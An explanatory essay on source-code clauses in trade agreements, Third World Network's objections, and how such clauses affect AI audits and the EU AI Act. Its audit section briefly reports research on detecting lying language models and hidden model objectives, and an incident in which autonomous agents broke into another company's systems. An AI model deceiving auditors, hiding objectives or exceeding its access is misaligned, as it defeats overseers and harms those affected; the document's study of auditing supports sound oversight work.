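# Third World Network on trade rules that bar governments from requiring source code and algorithms

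## What do source code clauses in trade agreements forbid?

Third World Network (TWN) is a non-profit research and advocacy organisation in Penang, Malaysia, that works on development and on relations between rich and poor countries. Since at least 2017, its legal adviser, Sanya Reid Smith, has opposed treaty provisions that bar governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over, or even show, the source code of their software. She argues that governments, especially in developing countries, would lose a power they need to regulate software, including AI.

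A source code clause is usually a single article in the digital trade chapter of a free trade agreement, a treaty in which two or more countries open their markets to each other and accept common rules. Maciel (2026) observes in *Data and Digital Trade Law* that governments now write new digital trade rules mainly in these agreements, outside the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some WTO members have proposed a source code clause there too. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, dates the first binding clauses to 2018, although Japan and Mongolia had signed one in 2015.

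### Source code, algorithms and who sees them

Source code is the text of a computer program as a programmer writes it, in a language such as Python or Java. Dorobantu, Ostmann and Hitrova give a short example in their 2021 primer for trade negotiators, a chapter in CEPR's *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade*. Their program asks for the user's age, converts the answer to a whole number, and displays one message about voting if the number is 18 or more and another if it is lower. Anyone who knows a little Python can see the rule by reading the code. The computer runs a machine-readable translation called object code, which is what software companies commonly ship while keeping the source code private.

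An algorithm is the method a program follows, rather than its text. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) defines it as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and the Korea-Singapore digital agreement, in the draft from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2022), uses the same definition. In the voting example, the algorithm is the comparison with 18, which a programmer could also write in Java or in plain English. Copyright protects the wording of a program but not the underlying method. Mercurio and Yu, in another chapter of the CEPR volume, suggest that this gap may be why some recent agreements protect algorithms by name.

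In machine learning, the programmer writes code that extracts patterns from examples. The patterns are stored in model weights, the numbers that largely determine what the finished system does. Weights are distinct from the code that runs the system, and none of the four treaties compared below mentions them.

Showing source code to a regulator, which keeps it confidential, is different from publishing it, which lets anyone read it, including competitors. The standard prohibition covers both because it bars governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to" source code. It therefore applies to a rule that inspectors may read a program on the company's own premises as well as a rule that the company must post it online. Treaties that allow confidential access do so through exceptions.

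Dorobantu and colleagues also divide official demands for code by timing. An authority may want to read code before a product goes on sale, as part of the approval that many countries already require for medical devices and vehicles, or afterwards, when something has gone wrong. Their example is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients doses hundreds of times too high between 1985 and 1987. Investigators traced the deaths and injuries in large part to errors in its source code. Approval procedures rarely involved reading source code when the primer appeared in 2021, but Dorobantu and colleagues expected the spread of machine learning to change that.

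### The reason governments give

Supporters of the clauses want to stop forced technology transfer, the practice of making a foreign company hand over technology as a condition of entering a market. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, lists the protection of source code and algorithms from forced disclosure among the USMCA's most important commitments. Supporters worry that a company will apply for a licence or a safety certificate, an official will ask for the source code, and a local rival will later have a product that works the same way. Irion cites an OECD paper that records complaints of this sort about registration, certification and approval procedures.

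These complaints usually concern China. The US Trade Representative treated demands for source code as part of forced technology transfer in China, according to Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation*. In *Negotiating competing interests in the Datasphere*, Basu describes the broader American accusation that Chinese authorities use administrative measures to coerce US firms into passing technology to Chinese ones. Basu adds that technology transfer can help companies in poorer countries catch up, which is one reason not all developing countries regard it as an abuse.

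The rationale does not fit every treaty that contains the clause. As Irion points out, nobody accuses the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States of forcing technology transfers, yet these governments put the clause into agreements with one another. In her view, they regard it as a "gold standard" and expect its spread to strengthen their position in later negotiations. If so, the clause between the EU and the UK is aimed mainly at future negotiating partners.

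In *Written evidence* to a House of Lords inquiry in 2024, Jones, Collins and colleagues doubt that this has worked. They find little compelling evidence that the clauses protect technology companies, partly because the governments that practise forced transfer have not signed treaties that contain them. That is a fair objection to the clauses as a present remedy, but a weaker one to the strategy Irion describes, which depends on other governments signing later.

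### Four treaties compared

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a 2018 treaty among eleven Pacific countries, which the United Kingdom later joined. Its source code article comes from the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States helped negotiate and then abandoned. Article 14.17 bars a government from demanding source code, or access to it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person of another member country, or products containing that software. The ban covers only mass-market software and exempts software for critical infrastructure. It therefore seems not to cover code that a firm writes for a single client, or the software that runs a power grid, if a grid counts as critical infrastructure.

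The article has exceptions for commercially negotiated contracts and for patent matters, including court orders in patent disputes. It also lets a government require a company to modify its source code to comply with the law. It has no exception that lets a regulator, or a court outside patent disputes, read the code. As Jones and colleagues note, a government may therefore order a change to code that it has no right under the article to inspect. Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* explains that member countries could also exempt particular national measures from the source code duty by listing them, but only if the other members agreed.

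The USMCA, also from 2018, has a wider prohibition and a wider exception. The International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), the US government's copy of the chapter, has neither the mass-market limit nor the carve-out for critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 covers any software that a person of another member country owns, together with any algorithm "expressed in that source code". In return, regulators and courts may require a company to preserve its code and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. A footnote adds that such disclosure does not cost the code its status as a trade secret. (The drafting is a little loose. A court may issue the order, but read literally the code then goes to "the regulatory body".)

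The United States and Japan largely copied this article into their 2019 digital trade agreement. The USMCA is now under joint review. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (July 2026) lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes, but found no comprehensive US or Mexican proposal for the digital chapter in published government text.

The EU and the UK took another route in their Trade and Cooperation Agreement of 2020. Article 207, in the text from the Council of the EU, omits the words about import, distribution, sale or use. On its face it bars a demand for source code for any purpose at all, so nearly everything turns on the exceptions, which come in layers:

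- Courts and administrative tribunals may require code, and so may competition authorities that are acting to prevent or remedy a distortion of competition.
- Regulators may require it under laws on "the protection of public safety with regard to users online", if they guard against unauthorised disclosure.
- The article leaves alone the enforcement of intellectual property rights, and also code that a company hands over voluntarily, for instance under a procurement contract.
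- For certification procedures, it confirms that the treaty's general exceptions apply.

The wording on courts differs from that in the EU's 2018 agreement in principle with Mexico, where the exception covered courts, tribunals and competition authorities only when they were remedying a violation of competition law. Article 207 does not mention algorithms. Irion doubts that the omission matters much, because an algorithm written in source code is part of the source code. No treaty she examined defines "source code", so a tribunal would have to use the ordinary meaning of the words.

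The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which China and fourteen other Asia-Pacific countries signed in 2020, has no source code clause. *Electronic Commerce*, the Australian foreign ministry's copy of the agreement's e-commerce chapter, lists source code only among the "current and emerging issues" that the members are to discuss. The chapter is also outside the treaty's dispute settlement system, pending a general review.

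| Agreement | Software covered | Names algorithms? | Who may still demand code under the clause itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (2018) | Mass-market software and products containing it, except critical infrastructure | No | Authorities in patent matters only; governments may require changes to code |
| USMCA (2018) | All software that a person of another member owns | Yes | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation or proceeding |
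| EU-UK (2020) | All software that a person of the other side owns | No | Courts and tribunals; competition authorities; regulators protecting the safety of users online |
| RCEP (2020) | None (no clause) | No | Not applicable: RCEP sets no limit |

Malaysia is one of seven countries that belong to both the CPTPP and RCEP. Each source code clause protects only software that belongs to a person of another member, so Malaysia must follow the CPTPP clause when dealing with a Japanese software company, but RCEP leaves it free to demand code from a Chinese one. The clauses also do not protect a country's own companies. A government could in principle still demand code from domestic firms alone, but a safety rule that exempts every foreign product would be of little use.

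More recent clauses are drafted differently from these four. *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements* (Hsu, 2025) examines how the exceptions have changed as regulators work out how to deal with AI. The UK-Ukraine digital trade agreement, which illustrates the trend, extends the right to demand code to "a designated conformity assessment body", an organisation that checks products against standards, and drops the word "specific" before "investigation". Jones and colleagues, who are generally critical of the clauses, consider these changes significant progress and read the new text as allowing checks before a product goes on sale.

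### How the exceptions work together

A government that wants to see source code can rely on two kinds of exceptions. Clause-specific exceptions are written into the source code article itself. A demand that fits one of them does not breach the article and needs no further justification. General exceptions are treaty-wide defences for measures that serve aims such as public morals, public order or health. A government needs these when its demand does conflict with the clause, and it has to show that its reasons excuse the conflict.

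Source code clauses do not cover some government demands. The USMCA's digital chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry that buys software can make access to the code a term of the purchase. Jones and colleagues find the same exclusion in the CPTPP.

Suppose a law requires every carmaker to submit its engine-control code to the transport regulator before selling a new model. Treating domestic and foreign carmakers alike would not be a defence, because, as Irion notes, a demand for code can breach the clause without discriminating. Under the CPTPP, the parties would first argue over whether engine-control software is mass-market software. If it is, none of the clause's own exceptions would apply, and the government would need to rely on a general exception.

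Under the USMCA, the regulator could certainly demand the code of a single model that it suspected of breaking the rules. A standing duty on all models is harder to fit under the word "specific", and Irion reads the exception as limited to case-by-case enforcement. Under the EU-UK agreement, the law would probably count as a certification procedure, to which the general exceptions expressly apply. This helps the government, but the law would still have to pass the tests those exceptions set. The agreement's title on Digital Trade also reaffirms each side's right to regulate for aims such as safety and consumer protection, but it adds no separate defence for source code.

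The general exceptions are hard to meet. Treaties typically model them on Article XIV of the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a WTO treaty. A government that invokes such an exception must show that its measure serves one of the listed aims and is necessary for it, which in WTO practice means that no less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The measure must also avoid arbitrary discrimination and disguised protection of local firms. Exceptions for national security are easier to meet, according to Irion, but a rule on car emissions would be unlikely to qualify.

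The government that wants the code bears the burden of proof. Basu cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the general exceptions failed in 38 of the 40 WTO disputes where tribunals considered them. Those disputes concerned many kinds of trade measures, so the figure is better evidence of how strict the tests are than of how a tribunal would treat a demand for source code.

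A breach has consequences only if another government pursues it. Jones and colleagues point out that the software's owner cannot normally invoke the clause. A carmaker that objects to the law therefore has to persuade its home government to bring the case.

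## What does Third World Network say governments would lose?

Reid Smith's case against source code clauses is mostly a list of things that public authorities do with code, or may soon want to do. She made it in *Some preliminary implications of WTO source code proposal*, the fourth of five briefing papers in Third World Network's *TWN Briefings for WTO 11th Ministerial Conference, Buenos Aires* (2017). Rich countries hoped to open negotiations on digital trade at the conference, held in December 2017. Four months later, Reid Smith (2018) named sixteen affected areas, in a few words each, in *Some Implications of Some Proposed Ecommerce Rules*, a set of slides for the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD).

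Five of the sixteen concern safety or health: car safety, car emissions, medical devices such as pacemakers, nuclear power stations, and quality control in medicine factories. Four more are tax, financial regulation, insurance and gambling. Another five are competition, discrimination, intellectual property, criminal law, and evidence in other lawsuits (her example is whether a breathalyser is accurate). The last two are government procurement and open source software, including in voting machines.

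Another slide lists sixteen ministries that the e-commerce proposals as a whole would affect, including health, environment, defence and culture. In *Digital Trade Rules*, James (2020) concludes that trade officials are negotiating away powers that belong to other parts of government. James coordinates Our World Is Not for Sale, a network of campaign groups, and cites Reid Smith's briefings throughout.

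The slides give almost no examples. The Consumers Association of Penang's *CAP submission on IPEF* gives many, with footnotes to the 2017 briefing. (IPEF is the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of talks that the United States launched in 2022.) S. M. Mohamed Idris led both the association and TWN until his death in 2019, so the submission restates TWN's case rather than providing independent support for it.

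Perhaps the clearest example is Nevada's gambling regulator, which routinely requires access to the source code of gaming machines. A CPTPP member that copied Nevada's rule would risk breaching the clause whenever the machines came from another member, at least if gaming machines count as mass-market products.

Much of the list assumes a clause with few exceptions, like the CPTPP's, and even that clause leaves procurement largely unaffected. The USMCA's exception would let governments keep much of the rest in a specific case. The Consumers Association of Penang acknowledges that later treaties have wider exceptions, but argues that negotiators had already seen that the original Trans-Pacific text was too narrow, and the CPTPP still took effect with that text unchanged. Its members cannot widen the exceptions without a new negotiation. Because software changes faster than treaties, the next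 gap will be just as hard to close. This seems to me the most durable part of the case, since it does not depend on any one entry in the list.

### Cars

According to the submission, Toyota brakes suddenly stopped working, people died, a US agency enlisted experts to check the software, and experts for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit read the source code and found the fault responsible.

Third World Network's submission claims too much about the Toyota case. The complaints were mainly about cars that sped up when the driver didn't intend it. The US road safety regulator asked NASA for help, and NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. In 2011 they reported no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous incidents. The regulator blamed accelerator pedals that stuck or caught on floor mats, which investigators can discover without seeing any code. Two years later,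 in an Oklahoma case over a fatal crash, a software expert who had studied the code for the plaintiffs testified that defects in it could leave the throttle open. The jury found Toyota liable for that crash, but the cause of the others remained in dispute.

Still, the authorities did need the code, and they got it. Without access, a regulator could not have ruled out the electronics as a cause in 2011, nor could the plaintiffs have shown that they were one. The example therefore supports Reid Smith on the need for access, even though the two readings of the code reached different conclusions.

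How far the Toyota case counts against the clauses depends on the treaty. Toyota is Japanese, and the US-Japan agreement has the same kind of exception as the USMCA, so American officials could repeat the inquiry today. A Malaysian regulator would have no such exception under the CPTPP. The CPTPP clause forbids only demands made as a condition for selling or using the car, so the regulator could argue that a demand made after a crash is allowed. That argument is reasonable, but a regulator might not want to rely on it in an urgent inquiry.

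Volkswagen is a weaker example, because source code played no part in exposing its deception. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The authorities needed to see how the cars behaved on the road. Engineers from West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars, drove them in California and in 2014 reported nitrogen oxide emissions many times the legal limit. American regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation until it admitted the deception in September 2015.

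The Consumers Association of Penang lists emissions among the things regulators "may wish" to check in future. Reading the code might have caught the deception years earlier, and code can help prove intent. But it might also have caught nothing, because a company willing to cheat on a test could submit a clean version of the program. Inspectors would have to confirm that the code they read was the code in the cars, and road tests would still cost less.

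### Amazon and competition law

By 2023, when she spoke at an UNCTAD session, Reid Smith had added Amazon to her examples. Digital Watch's summary of the session, *How can trade rules shape the future of the digital economy?* (2023), has one line on Amazon, about American cases that involve checking the company's algorithms for abuse of dominance. The summary is machine-generated, and Digital Watch warns that it may contain errors.

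The summary does not identify a case, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, a little over two months before the talk. Among other things, the FTC alleges that Amazon used a pricing algorithm, called Project Nessie inside the company, to predict when rival shops would follow a price increase, and raised prices where it expected them to. Amazon disputes this account. To prove its allegation, the FTC has to show what the algorithm was for and how it affected prices. In its public complaint, the FTC relies on internal company documents and the effects on prices, not on source code. Emails between managers may well be better evidence of the algorithm's purpose than the program itself.

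A further difficulty, which I think helps Reid Smith more than it hurts her, is that source code clauses protect only foreign-owned software. Amazon is American, so no such treaty could have impeded the FTC. Because big technology companies are concentrated in a few places, a clause that looks reciprocal will bind most governments in their dealings with those companies while leaving the companies' home governments free.

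According to the Consumers Association of Penang, the competition laws of Canada and Malaysia allow officials to inspect or seize anything, including source code and algorithms. Both countries belong to the CPTPP, and the association says the agreement's members are now "unable to implement" such provisions. That claim is too strong. ERIA (2025), a policy brief from a research institute that serves the governments of South-East and East Asia, still records Malaysian provisions for access to code in criminal investigations, three years after the CPTPP took effect there. The clause leaves domestic law in force but gives other governments grounds to complain when Malaysia applies that law to their companies.

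Competition authorities sometimes need to do more than inspect source code. The association notes that the FTC has in the past ordered companies to transfer source code, as a remedy for anti-competitive conduct or a condition of a merger. Such orders are usually meant to let another company compete. Among the newer exceptions, the USMCA's covers code that a company makes available to the regulator but does not mention code that goes to a rival. The EU-UK exception does cover remedies that a competition authority imposes, so it would better suit a government that wants to keep this power.

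### Tax and finance

Reid Smith cites no tax case comparable to Toyota's, and her slides on the subject contain only the word "taxation". The Consumers Association of Penang names no case either, but it says that tax authorities in countries such as the United States can obtain the source code of software used for accounting, preparing returns or tax planning. An auditor might want the code when a program has calculated a company's tax liability and nobody can reproduce the result from the books.

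American law treats demands for source code as a last resort. Section 7612 of the US tax code, which describes the software in nearly the same words, generally prohibits the Internal Revenue Service from demanding the code. Outside criminal inquiries and a few other cases, the agency may do so only if it cannot otherwise check an item on a return, specifies the part it needs, and judges that the need outweighs the risk to trade secrets. So ordinary records usually suffice, but Congress thought the remaining cases important enough to keep the power. A demand that met those conditions would probably fit the USMCA's exception for a specific examination, but it would not fit any of the exceptions in the CPTPP clause.

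TWN returned to the subject in 2020 with *How ‘Digital Trade’ Rules Would Impede Taxation of the Digitalised Economy*, a report by Kelsey, Bush and colleagues. They include the non-disclosure of source code and algorithms among the trade rules most relevant to taxing digital companies, but give it only about a page out of more than 140. They devote a whole chapter to the proposed permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which they call the most immediate threat to developing countries' public finances. They are also concerned about companies that keep data and servers abroad, and companies that operate in a country without any local presence.

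Kelsey and colleagues also warn that the exceptions for tax measures in recent trade agreements are "variable and especially complicated". A finance ministry with few trade lawyers may not be able to tell whether an exception covers a particular demand for source code, and may drop the demand to be safe, an effect that would not show up in a count of disputes.

The dispute over financial regulators' access to source code is better documented. The Penang submission says that two American agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), have access to the code of high-frequency trading programs, which can worsen a sudden fall in the market. In 2015 the CFTC proposed going further by requiring trading firms to keep a copy of their code in a repository. Markets Media's *The CFTC's Source Code Dilemma* (2016), an opinion piece, predicted "complete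 open warfare" with Wall Street if the agency insisted. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020.

The episode shows that companies resist giving even their own country's regulator routine access, so foreign firms' objections don't necessarily mean that a government is stealing technology. A later CFTC can revive the rule through its ordinary procedures, but a government that has accepted a source code clause needs its treaty partners' consent to change that clause.

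### Discrimination, algorithms and AI

The 2018 slides do not mention AI by name. The closest entry is on anti-discrimination law, since a government may want to know why a program rejects more loan applications from one group than from another. The Consumers Association of Penang says that regulators may want to check both code and algorithms for discrimination, and cites UnBias (2018), briefing notes from a British university project on algorithmic fairness. The notes list several sources of bias, including unrepresentative training data, careless data handling, an unsuitable model and a badly designed algorithm. Source code could expose some of these faults, but it would not normally contain the training data, so the right to read code is at best a partial answer to discrimination.

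Reid Smith's reasoning extends easily to AI, but in the records of the public talks, other speakers are the ones who bring it up. *Trade norms on access to the source code* (2019), Digital Watch's report on a WTO panel, attributes the points about AI to the moderator and to Quan Zhao of the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the WTO. In the 2023 summary, Burcu Kilic and Rashmi Banga raise AI, while Reid Smith speaks of algorithms. TWN's news service did make the connection explicitly in November 2019, when Kanth's *Pluri-talks on e-commerce takes up controversial issues* (2019) linked the source code negotiations to the control that large American and Chinese companies have over AI.

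### Does existing law already protect code?

If governments may inspect code, companies need some protection against officials who misuse it. According to Digital Watch's report of the 2019 panel, Reid Smith said WTO rules already provide it. The main one is TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which requires members to protect computer programs by copyright and to give companies legal means against people who dishonestly acquire or use their trade secrets. If an official passed a program to a local firm, the program's owner could sue that firm under laws the country must already have.

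The best reply is that TRIPS applies too late. It deals mainly with what people do with code once they have it, and does not generally stop a government from asking for it. A foreign company whose code has leaked must sue, often in the courts of the country whose officials leaked it, and no judgment can make the code secret again. Copyright is also little help against a rival who learns the method and writes a new program. A ban on asking for code prevents these problems but also blocks honest inspections, so the choice depends largely on how common dishonest ones are.

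James calls the clauses "TRIPS-plus" because they go beyond what TRIPS requires. She objects that they would impose new duties even on the least developed countries, which she says are currently exempt from TRIPS. She adds, citing Reid Smith, that patent holders usually have to disclose their inventions, including source code, in return for protection. This overstates patent law, which requires an applicant to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. For software, that rarely means handing over the full program.

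Leaks also matter for security. According to Digital Watch, Zhao told the 2019 panel that companies fear disclosure would help hackers. James responds by citing a US Department of Defense statement that published code also helps defenders, because many people can find and repair its flaws. This argument supports open source software but does little to support regulator access, because few people would check a ministry's confidential copy for flaws, and a thief who broke in would get everything. Inspecting the code on the company's premises avoids most of this risk, since no copy leaves the building.

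Digital Watch also reports that Reid Smith said authorities can test software only when its code is open to the public. This may well be a summariser's error, because it contradicts her own examples. NASA, for instance, did not need Toyota's code to be public to test it.

*Why Does The US Hate Digital Trade?*, from the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, makes the most practical reply to the claim that governments would lose the power to regulate. It discusses an EU proposal on sharing source code that met objections based on a trade agreement. The requested changes would have allowed sharing only when necessary and stopped public bodies from posting the code online. In the newsletter's view, the agreement left the EU free to regulate and improved the proposal. However, the EU has many trade lawyers and a market that no software company can ignore, and TWN doubts that a smaller government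 would fare as well.

### Development and investment

Reid Smith also argues, in the 2019 report's paraphrase, that restrictions on access to code could hinder developing countries' right to development. James explains one way this could happen. Because source code is a form of technology, the clauses would prohibit technology transfer requirements that the WTO's agreement on investment measures now permits. She points out that rich countries protected and supported their own industries while those industries were growing.

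An exception for regulators or courts would not meet this objection, because the clauses exist to remove this power. TWN's allies see its removal as the loss of a development policy, while supporters of the clauses see it as an end to extortion.

The case for giving up the power to require source code rests on investment. A company that expects to lose its code can stay away or sell an older product, and then the country gets neither the technology nor the service. A government might gain the most from a promise that other states can enforce if foreign investors distrust its courts. But if the clauses do little to protect technology companies, as Jones and colleagues concluded, they can hardly do much to attract them. The argument that access to code helps development has a similar weakness, because a transfer rule does not supply the engineers a local firm needs to maintain a payment system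 and build the next version.

### Who wrote the proposals

Reid Smith's last argument is about the Joint Statement Initiative (JSI), the negotiations that some WTO members began in 2019. According to Digital Watch's summary of her 2023 talk, most of the early proposals came from rich members such as Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the text had come to resemble those members' own trade agreements. A country that joined late would presumably have to accept rules it hadn't helped write.

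Third World Network reported in 2019 that the United States, Japan and the EU had each proposed banning governments from requiring source code. James traces the wider programme to American proposals at the WTO in July 2016 and to earlier lobbying by technology companies. Govindrajan and Singh, writing in a trade law journal, find that the JSI proposals seem to ignore the pressing concerns of developing countries.

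A rule is not bad just because countries had unequal roles in writing it, and developing countries did have some opportunity to raise other subjects. IISD (2021), a study from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, notes that the organisers' agendas left space for measures to help countries take part in digital trade, while the proposals centred on data and source code. James reports that the heads of the WTO and UNCTAD urged developing countries to join, arguing that they would be better served inside the talks than outside. She thinks this advice was naive because those countries had gained so little from earlier rounds.

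Poorer countries also faced pressure from outside the West to sign up to the JSI. At the 2023 session, Jane Kelsey, an author of TWN's tax report, singled out China, according to the machine-generated summary. Despite rich countries' sponsorship, the draft that the organisers circulated in March 2024 had no source code clause, as Kanth (2024) reported in *JSI e-com draft text undermines digital industrialization in South* for TWN's own news service.

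## Would a source code clause stop a government from auditing an AI system?

In an AI audit, a regulator or an independent party checks whether an AI system is safe, fair or compliant with the law. Depending on the purpose, the auditor may need the source code, the model weights, the training data or the company's internal documents, or may only need to query the system and record its answers. Most source code clauses name only source code, or source code and algorithms. Their effect on audits therefore depends on how much an auditor learns from code and how broadly a tribunal would interpret "source code".

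### What auditors need to see

Auditors with black-box access can only query a system and observe its outputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes this from white-box access, which adds the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer). It puts code in a separate category, outside-the-box access, along with documentation, data and the company's own test results. An engineer could read every line of a hiring program and still not know whether it marks women down, because that may depend on weights the model learned from past hiring decisions.

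Code does show which details about an applicant the program collects, how it prepares the data, what goal the developers trained the model to meet, and any rules they wrote by hand, such as automatic rejection of anyone with a two-year gap in employment. Irion thinks code review can work well in a targeted investigation, to find the source of a problem that someone has already noticed. Her example is Volkswagen, where academics located the part of the engine software that cheated on emissions tests. (They did so after the scandal broke, and they worked from the compiled software in the cars.)

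Some audits need only a system's outputs. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the audit compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If a program passes 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The auditor needs records of who applied and who got through, but not the code. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) draws on an auditing firm's experience to discuss the law's limitations, including difficulties with data requirements, the choice of metrics and unreliable data, which reading the code would not solve.

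Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's access, number of queries and size. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Internal access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries also helped a good deal, as one would expect, because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs.

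Internal access mattered much more when the company might cheat. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Its average score rose to about 0.7 once it could see the internal layers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

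Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layer. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on. The auditors in these experiments had neither source code nor the models' weights, but Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only query access did not.

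*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors at the lowest level query the system for a few weeks or months, read some documents and rely largely on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not intentional concealment. Auditors who also get logs, samples of training data and staff interviews can detect cherry-picked test results. To catch most concealment, auditors need white-box access to every model and authority to examine any system, which would presumably include its code.

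Regulators rarely start with that much access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an external regulator brought in after an incident as a typical black-box investigator, who needs the company's cooperation to see more. That cooperation can be limited. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. A government that wants more access needs the legal power to compel it, and a source code clause may limit that power.

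### How far "source code" stretches

If "source code" means only the text of a program, a standard clause does not cover weights, training data or query access. Irion argues that the term may mean more. Nobody disputes that it covers a decision rule written by a programmer, but she argues that its ordinary meaning does not clearly exclude machine-generated code either. A machine-learning algorithm expressed in code would then also be protected, and only an algorithm that has not yet been put into code would fall outside the clause.

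*AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government that Irion co-wrote, goes further and suggests that "source code" could reasonably include training data. That is hard to accept as an ordinary meaning, because training data, such as a table of past job applicants, does not instruct a computer to do anything. Model weights are a closer case, but they are numbers, not text in a programming language.

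Irion's most far-reaching claim concerns application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which other software sends a system inputs and receives its outputs. Because APIs are written in source code, in her view a law that made companies open them to auditors could breach the clause. This reading would block even black-box testing. It seems a stretch, because an auditor can send queries through an API without seeing its code. Her argument would be stronger against a law that required companies to hand over the API's own code.

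Irion's argument about the exceptions is stronger. As the carmaker example showed, most of them cover individual cases, not a general duty to audit every high-risk system. They also apply to public bodies, not to the academics, journalists and private firms that do much of the auditing. A government could still invoke the treaty's general exceptions, but she notes that this defence is riskier because there are no agreed international standards for governing algorithms. She expects a law limited to high-risk systems to be easier to defend than a broad one.

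### What happened to the EU's AI Act

Irion raised the conflict before the EU published its AI bill. In January 2021 she presented a study for the German consumer federation to members of the European Parliament and the European Commission. According to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021), the study found that the clause restricted the EU's right to regulate AI in several important ways.

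She later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request, and Bertuzzi's *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (2023) reported on them for the news site Euractiv. Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* reproduces much of the detail. In a note dated 9 April 2021, the Commission's trade department asked its digital policy department to narrow the draft to match the EU-UK trade agreement. The draft gave "full" access to source code to market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and to notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some products before sale. The trade department wanted the word "full" removed in both places, the notified bodies' access limited to assessing whether a high-risk system met the rules, and everyone who saw the code bound by confidentiality duties. All the changes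 appeared in the proposal that the Commission published later that month.

This is good evidence that a source code clause can change a law without any dispute or complaint. It is less clear how much the EU lost. Confidentiality is a sensible condition, and an inspector checking compliance with the AI Act has little use for unrelated code. Jones and colleagues nevertheless see the episode as a reduction in the EU's regulatory ambitions, while Most Favoured Nation welcomes it as proof that digital trade rules have an effect.

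The final EU AI Act gives authorities less access to source code than to documentation and data. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's online text with amendments up to July 2026, market surveillance authorities get full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their tasks. They get source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess a high-risk system and tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asked the EU to remove the Act's provisions on access to source code, but Article 74 still contains one.

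The proposal that Irion analysed in 2022 allowed a review of source code for certification before sale. Annex VII of the final Act instead gives notified bodies access to "the training and trained models", including relevant parameters, again as a last resort. This may well be more useful to an auditor, since the parameters of a trained model include its weights. It also avoids the trade clause, if weights are not source code. The change came later in the legislative process, so the April 2021 note cannot by itself explain it.

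The Commission has wider powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Article 92 lets it request access through APIs or other means, "including source code". Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since August 2026, lists source code and model weights as separate items and lets the Commission ask for every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission must issue a decision for each model and fit the access to the purpose of the evaluation. EU law distinguishes code from weights, but a tribunal interpreting another treaty would not have to follow that distinction.

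### A hiring law under the US-Malaysia agreement

The Malaysia–United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, signed in October 2025, contains an unusually broad prohibition. Suppose Malaysia passes a law requiring every seller of hiring software to submit its source code for a government audit before sale.

Article 3.4(1) bars Malaysia from requiring US persons to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business there. An American seller that refused to submit its code could not sell, so the ban clearly covers the law. As with the carmakers, treating local sellers the same way would be no defence. Unlike the CPTPP's ban, this one is not limited to mass-market software, and it binds only Malaysia.

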